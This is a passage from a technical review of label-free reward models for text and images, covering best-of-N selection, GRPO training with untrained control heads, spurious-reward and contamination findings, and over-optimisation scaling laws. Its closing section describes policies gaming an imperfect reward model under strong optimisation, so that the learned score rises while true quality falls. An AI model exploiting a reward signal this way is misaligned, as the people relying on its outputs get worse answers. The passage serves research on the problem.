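Training without labels does not always cause this failure. Li and colleagues also trained heads on the 2-billion-parameter backbone only on captions with changed words, without the main recipe's reordered, spliced and borrowed captions. The head trained with one changed word per caption scored 63.0% on the general questions, about 20 points above the main recipe's head, while the head trained with every editable word changed scored 54.7%. The sets of captions differed in size and in several kinds of edit, so it is unclear which difference helped. The reordered and spliced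 copies are a plausible cause of the failure because they are shorter than the originals, and a head trained on them could learn to favour longer answers.

Transfer was also weaker with a different backbone family. On GLM-4.1V-9B, the recipe raised the VL-RewardBench score from 57.0% to 60.2%. Taking the score from the last layer gave 59.8%, so the choice of layer made almost no difference. The gain was much larger on Multimodal RewardBench, which Li and colleagues used to choose their layers, where the score rose from 56.5% to 69.2%.

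### Equal averages can hide different skills

A good overall score can also hide what a model has learned. Li and colleagues trained two heads on different subsets of the same edits. The heads nearly tied on Multimodal RewardBench but had different strengths on VL-RewardBench. One was better at detecting hallucinations by 6.4 points, or about 48 questions. That gap is nearly three standard errors, so it is probably real. The other head did better on reasoning by about 21 questions, which is less than two standard errors and could be partly chance.

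A repeat of the comparison on the 4-billion-parameter backbone used a third as many pairs. The head trained on edits that CLIP could detect again did better on hallucinations, by 4.4 points. It also led by 1.6 points on the trainable categories, where the two heads had been about tied before. The repeat makes it more likely that the choice of edits affects which errors a head can recognise, even if the exact trade-off varies.

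The same problem could affect the results on mathematical text. Fan and colleagues' figure of 7.4 points for "other" domains covers four quite different skills. Two training runs could produce the same average even if one model had learned to check facts and the other to detect a change of subject. Borrowed continuations teach staying on topic most directly, so a large gain in that skill would be much less surprising than an equal gain in factual accuracy.

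### Other text and other teams

Fan and colleagues used only mathematical text, so their experiments cannot show whether mathematics was necessary, helpful or irrelevant to transfer. The pages also contain plenty of ordinary prose, including explanations, instructions and forum arguments, which may account for some of the apparent transfer.

No other team appears to have published a replication. In spring 2026, the researchers' Hugging Face page had the two sets of training text but no trained models, so others could repeat the training but not test the original reward models for a bias toward short answers or refusals. The follow-up on images is not an independent check, because its team overlaps with the original one and it changes the data, backbone and loss.

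A useful next experiment would run the same recipe on 11 million tokens of pages on another subject, such as history or cookery, with several random heads for each subject. If the Math score still rose by about 16 points, the training text would mostly serve to connect the score to knowledge already in the backbone. If the Math gain disappeared while Safety still rose, only the Math gain would depend on the mathematical pages.

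## Using the score to select answers and to train a model

Benchmark designers pick answers that differ in quality, but in practice a reward model has to rank answers that a single policy wrote to the same question, which may be much more alike. Fan and colleagues tested their web-trained models on this task, first by selecting answers and then by training policies. Both uses raised accuracy, but an untrained head also produced most of the largest gain in policy training.

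### Best-of-N selection on text

Three instruction-tuned Llama policies, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, each wrote up to 32 answers per question on four tests. GSM8K and MATH500 (500 competition problems) are closer to the web text used in training than IFEval and ToxiGen are. IFEval contains instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, and in ToxiGen the policy judges whether a statement is hateful. Fan and colleagues compared two of their reward models, the 3-billion-parameter Llama and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, with choosing at random and with two Skywork models trained on labelled pairs.

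The Llama reward model brought little or no gain with the smallest policy and clear gains with the larger ones, especially on mathematics. The Qwen reward model brought much larger gains, which often kept growing with N. The two Skywork models still did better in most settings, although their lead shrank as the policies grew. On MATH500 and ToxiGen, the Qwen model matched or beat at least one of them in several cases.

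In the ToxiGen test, the policy is prompted to reply "Yes" or "No", so its 32 answers are mostly copies of those two words, and the reward model only has to score the correct word higher. The result therefore measures whether the reward model can recognise a hateful statement, but not whether using it to select answers would steer a chatbot away from writing one.

The summary measure also favours the reward model. Fan and colleagues report the highest accuracy at any of six values of N, from 1 to 32, whereas a developer would have to pick N without seeing the test answers. Because there is nothing to select at N = 1, even a reward model that always chose badly could not score below the policy's own accuracy.

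They also left out two simple baselines. Majority voting picks the most common final answer and needs no reward model, and log-likelihood needs no reward training. Beating random choice shows that the score carries some information about correctness, but a developer would also want to know whether it beats these baselines.

### Why accuracy can fall as N grows

Score centering, the penalty on large scores, clearly improved answer selection. On GSM8K with the 8-billion-parameter policy, the centred model's best accuracy was 5.4 points above an untrained head's (the paper's text gives 5.2), and the uncentred model's was 2.8 points above. The centred model's accuracy rose with N and then levelled off. The uncentred model's accuracy peaked at a small N, which is where the 2.8-point gain comes from, then declined and eventually fell below random choice.

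A few extreme scores are enough to cause this. Suppose a policy answers 80% of questions correctly, and the reward model scores 1% of its answers, all of them wrong, far above the rest. The chance of drawing at least one of these is about 4% with four answers and about 28% with 32. Even if the reward model chose perfectly the rest of the time, its accuracy at N = 32 could not exceed 72%, which is 8 points worse than choosing at random. Random choice would pick one of these answers only 1% of the time, whatever the value of N.

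Fan and colleagues suggest that centering helps by reducing such outliers. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so shrinking them all by the same factor would not change which answers it selects. Centering must therefore have changed which answers scored highest. Reading the highest-scoring wrong answers from both models would show whether outliers were the cause.

### Policy training with a trained and an untrained head

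Fan and colleagues trained policies using GRPO, with eight answers per question and five passes through the training questions of GSM8K or MATH, a larger set of competition problems. They used only the Qwen reward model, which had done best at selecting answers. As a control, they repeated the training with the same Qwen backbone and a random head not trained on web text. The figures are accuracy on the test questions, in percent.

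| Reward model | 3B policy, MATH | 3B policy, GSM8K | 8B policy, MATH | 8B policy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.8 | 78.9 | 42.3 | 87.6 |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 41.9 | 83.3 | 44.7 | 88.2 |
| Skywork, 3 billion | 43.9 | 81.9 | 46.5 | 88.4 |
| Web-trained Qwen, 7 billion | 42.0 | 82.3 | 43.7 | 88.6 |
| Same Qwen, untrained head | 39.9 | 81.2 | 42.8 | 87.9 |

The web-trained model looks competitive with Skywork here and has the best result for the larger policy on GSM8K, but the untrained head's results are not much lower. The next table gives the gain over the starting policy in percentage points, and the untrained head's gain as a share of the web-trained model's.

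| Policy and test | Untrained head | Web-trained | Share without web training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, MATH | 13.1 | 15.2 | 86% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 2.3 | 3.4 | 68% |
| 8B, MATH | 0.5 | 1.4 | 36% |
| 8B, GSM8K | 0.3 | 1.0 | 30% |

Web training therefore added between 0.7 and 2.1 points. Fan and colleagues conclude that the learned reward, not the starting head, drives the improvements. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the first row, where the gain is by far the largest and most of it came without web training.

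The shares in the last two rows are imprecise because the gains are small. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the web-trained model's lead over the untrained head with the larger policy is about nine questions, and its lead over the better Skywork model is about three. The best evidence that web training helped is that the trained head beat the untrained one in all four cases. If the two heads were equally good and the four comparisons independent, that would happen one time in sixteen.

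On MATH with the smaller policy, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model beat the untrained control head by only 2 points, so matching Skywork on this test is weak evidence that reward training helped. With the larger policy on MATH, the untrained head gained almost nothing, the web-trained model gained 1.4 points, and the better Skywork model gained 4.2.

### What an untrained head can teach

An untrained reward head gives similar answers similar scores every time because its weights, though random, are fixed. Its backbone is also an instruction-tuned model larger than the 3-billion-parameter policy. GRPO then rescales the scores within each group, so even small score differences produce a full-sized training signal.

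Fan and colleagues capped answers at 512 tokens, and a step-by-step solution to a competition problem can easily run longer. An answer that hits the limit has no final result for the checking program to find, so it counts as wrong even if the reasoning was sound. The backbone also represents the last token of an unfinished answer very differently from the last token of a finished one, so a random head will tend to favour one kind or the other. If it happens to favour finished answers, the policy can easily learn to finish within the limit, and its accuracy will rise without its mathematics improving.

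The results on MATH fit this explanation. Training with each of four very different reward models raised the smaller policy's score from 26.8% to between 39.9% and 43.9%, as would be expected if they all fixed the same simple fault. The starting score also looks low, since another team measured the same policy at 36.8% on MATH-500, a subset of the same test, though with a different prompt and settings. This evidence is circumstantial, but counting how many answers hit the token limit before and after training would settle the question, as would retesting the original policy with a higher limit.

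Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found this kind of problem in much of the field. For seven widely discussed papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning, they compared each starting model's reported accuracy with official or standardised results. Most of the papers reported a starting accuracy that was much too low, and in quite a few cases the trained model did worse than the original model did when tested properly. They suspect the causes were unsuitable sampling temperatures, short token limits, and programs that failed to find the answer in the response. Training can fix all of these problems, but a better test can fix them without training.

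Each score for a trained model in the GRPO table comes from the best checkpoint across five passes. Choosing the best checkpoint favours lucky results, which inflates every gain and makes differences of about a point harder to trust.

The untrained head's preference for finished answers is also due to chance. Another random head might favour unfinished ones and make the policy worse. The paper gives policy-training results for only one untrained head, and the web-trained model started from the same head, so a lucky start would have helped both. Repeating the experiment with several heads would show how much web training adds on average.

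### Spurious rewards

In a better-known set of experiments, *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) went further and removed the information from the reward altogether. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% accuracy on MATH-500. Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 29.1 points, rewarding only answers that matched a wrong label raised it by 24.1, and rewarding answers by coin toss raised it by 21.4.

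Rewarding answers by coin toss should not improve the model, since each answer is as likely to gain as to lose. Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.05 can rise only to 0.06 before the limit stops it. A token at 0.9 would need to exceed 1.08, which is impossible, so the upper limit never holds it back. Over many updates, this shifts the policy toward tokens that were already likely. When the researchers turned clipping off, the steady improvement disappeared, and separate runs improved or worsened by chance.

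For this model, the existing preference happened to be useful. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code, and those answers were correct much more often than the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share above 90%. Making every answer start with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15 points without any training. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 36.8% to 8.2%.

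Shao and colleagues tested both Llama policies that Fan and colleagues later trained, and uninformative rewards generally failed to improve them or made them worse. Noise amplified by clipping is therefore unlikely to explain the 13.1-point gain from the untrained head. A fixed preference for some visible feature, such as a finished answer, is a more likely explanation, although the two teams used different training questions and prompts.

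*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) disputes where the Qwen gains came from, arguing that Qwen had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, Qwen's figure was zero. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. On these, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance, random rewards brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made it worse.

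Contamination and clipping could both contribute, because clipping could strengthen a habit of recalling answers as easily as a habit of writing code. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the contamination explanation and traces the switch from reasoning to recall to particular layers of the network. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) emphasises clipping, which it says mainly changes how varied the policy's choices are. Its authors believe that their training data does not overlap with Qwen's.

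The two sides agree on the practical lesson. Shao and colleagues warn in their revised abstract that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect real improvement in capability, and the conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends uninformative rewards as a routine control. Fan and colleagues' untrained head is a strict control of this kind because it keeps all the information in the backbone. Adding a coin-toss reward would separate the effect of GRPO from that of the backbone.

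### Selecting captions and answers about images

In the follow-up on images, Li and colleagues did compare their heads with the low-compute alternatives. Two Qwen3-VL policies, with 2 and 8 billion parameters, each wrote 16 answers to each of 2,500 prompts. The prompts came from two sets of image captions, two existing question sets (MathVista and MMMU), and a set of 500 hard questions that Claude, Anthropic's model, had written about photographs.

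They scored the captions with CHAIR, which compares the objects a caption mentions with a list of what is in the image. The figures here are the share of captions that mention at least one absent object, so lower is better. Heads trained on edited captions did not help. Averaged over the two policies and two caption sets, the rate was 39.7% for captions picked by the 8-billion-parameter head and 39.1% for captions picked at random. It was 37.1% for the policies' greedy captions, which are written by always taking the most likely next token. Perfect selection would have reached 7.7%, so the pools contained many better captions that the head did not pick.

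On MathVista and MMMU, majority voting beat the head by 1.4 to 3.8 points. Results on the hard questions were more favourable to the head. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after selection from 16 candidate answers.

| Selector | 2B policy | 8B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 67.2 | 64.8 |
| Shortest answer | 58.0 | 44.8 |
| Majority vote | 73.6 | 66.8 |
| Log-likelihood | 71.4 | 76.0 |
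| 2B trained head | 74.2 | 77.6 |
| 8B trained head | 76.2 | 74.0 |

With the larger policy, the trained heads beat majority voting by 10.8 and 7.2 points. On average, 85% of this policy's answers to a question agreed, and the majority was wrong about a third of the time, so voting mostly confirmed its mistakes. Most of the gain over voting did not require a trained head. Selecting answers by their log-likelihood under the untrained 2-billion-parameter backbone beat voting by 9.2 points, and the best head's further lead of 1.6 points was not statistically significant. The log-likelihood result was not merely due to a preference for short answers, since choosing the shortest answer did far worse than choosing at random.

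With the smaller policy, the trained heads, log-likelihood and the vote performed too similarly to tell apart. Li and colleagues conclude that the gain depends more on the policy's answers than on the reward model's benchmark score. For example, their 8-billion-parameter head scored slightly higher on VL-RewardBench, but their 2-billion-parameter head was 3.6 points better at choosing among the larger policy's answers.

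### Learning from the policy's own mistakes

The captioning failure follows from the choice of negatives. When the rejected texts are edited captions, the ideal score measures how little a caption looks like an edited one, which helps little in choosing among 16 unedited captions.

Li and colleagues therefore replaced the edits with the policy's own errors. They used automatic checks to sort the policy's 16 answers to each prompt into right and wrong, then made training pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same prompt. Of the 3,462 pairs, 70% came from MathVista and MMMU and the rest from captions, which they checked with CHAIR.

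A 2-billion-parameter head trained on these pairs picked captions with a hallucination rate of 32.1%, which is 5.1 points below the greedy captions (95% interval 3.1 to 7.1). But the pairs came from the same pools of answers used in the test, so the head had been trained on some of the captions it was choosing from. A more careful test left one of the two caption sets out of training and evaluated the head on that set alone. The head then reduced the rate by 4.1 points (1.1 to 6.9). The method therefore also works on new images, although even the 5.1-point reduction closes only about a sixth of the gap between greedy captions and perfect selection.

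Li and colleagues used CHAIR both to label the training data and to measure the final result, so the result can't reveal errors that CHAIR misses. CHAIR checks only a fixed list of everyday objects, so it misses a wrong colour, an invented action or any object that isn't on the list. A caption that mentions very little can also get a perfect score, so the head may have learned to prefer vague captions to accurate ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only a reduction in mentions of absent objects, and suggest POPE, a separate test of object hallucination, as a further check.

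Although the same head picked captions with fewer hallucinated objects, it did worse as a benchmark judge. It scored 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, against 67.9% for the head trained on edits, and 68.8% against 76.9% on the benchmark's hallucination items. Judging the benchmark is a different task from picking captions. Its pairs contain answers from other models and test errors that annotators chose, which Li and colleagues consider close to the errors that edits produce. The new head had instead learned to tell one policy's successes from its failures.

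This trade-off may be avoidable. On the 4-billion-parameter backbone, Li and colleagues trained a new head on 2,400 checked pairs and continued training an edit-trained head on the same pairs. The new head scored 61.6% on VL-RewardBench. The continued head scored 69.0%, slightly above the edit-trained head's 68.0%. They did not report how well the continued head selects captions, so it isn't clear whether it keeps both abilities. On the 2-billion-parameter backbone, starting from the edit-trained head made no difference.

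The method also worked for generated images. Each selector chose from 12 images, and an object detector checked whether the chosen one matched its prompt. Random choice passed 76.5% of the time. A head trained on edited captions did 6.5 points worse than random, and an 8-billion-parameter head trained on the image generator's own successes and failures did 5.4 points better. CLIP, the older image-matching model, did 3.0 points better than random without further training. As before, the same detector labelled the generator's images for training and scored the final choices.

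Li and colleagues used DPO to train the 2-billion-parameter captioning policy on its own answers in three ways. Pairs chosen by the 8-billion-parameter edit-trained head lowered the hallucination rate from 44.6% to 39.0%, and pairs from the automatic checks lowered it to 41.4%. Control pairs, in which chance decided which answer counted as better, lowered it to 41.2%, about 60% of the largest improvement. The head's pairs also made captions 7% shorter, which gave them fewer chances to mention an absent object. The error rate per object mentioned was 7.9% with the head's pairs and 8.2% with random ones, so the choice of pairs made little difference.

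### Optimising hard against an imperfect score

All these experiments optimised fairly gently against the reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) that stronger optimisation can turn a useful score into a harmful one. Measuring this with people would have taken an enormous number of judgements, so they used a "gold" reward model in place of human preferences. They trained other reward models on its labels and optimised against those. At first the gold score rose along with the learned one. With more optimisation, the learned score kept rising, but the gold score stalled and then fell. They called this over-optimisation, and it occurred with both best-of-N and reinforcement learning.

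For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a simple formula:

R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d = √KL

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. α and β depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. If α were 1 and β were 0.5, the gold score would peak at 1.36 when KL reached about 7.4, and would return to its starting value when KL reached about 55. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. In those experiments, smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

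More recent work asks how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model the true quality of answers as draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They prove that the average gain in true quality cannot exceed

σ √(2 × min(KL, log(1 + 2pM)))

where M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Up to a point, moving the policy further allows a larger gain. Beyond roughly log(pM), the data has no more information to give, and extra pressure can only exploit the reward model's errors.

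In one set of experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled between 600 and 300,000 pairs, and the reward models trained on these labels chose from up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The best gold score grew in line with √log M, where M is the number of labelled pairs. Going from 600 to 300,000 pairs raises √log M by only 40%. The pattern held when the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels.

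This bound does not apply directly to web text. Aouad and colleagues assume that the labels come from the true reward, apart from random noise, which more data averages out. If that held for Fan and colleagues' 222,000 web comparisons, they would support plenty of optimisation, since log M is about 12. But web comparisons are based on how well a passage fits its prompt. Where fit and quality disagree, training on more pages would reinforce the wrong ranking.

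The standard KL value for best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, which makes optimisation pressure easy to compare across experiments. The value is 1.8 for Li and colleagues' 16 answers and 2.5 for Fan and colleagues' 32, against 8.0 for 8,192. The uncentred web-trained model already did worse than random choice within the lower range. The centred model's accuracy had levelled off by N = 32 and could still decline at higher N. In policy training, a penalty kept the policy near its starting point, and Fan and colleagues do not report how far it moved. They list stronger optimisation as future work. GSM8K would suit such a test because its answers can be checked without a gold model. Extending the same accuracy curve from 32 answers to several thousand would show whether centring prevents the decline or only delays it.
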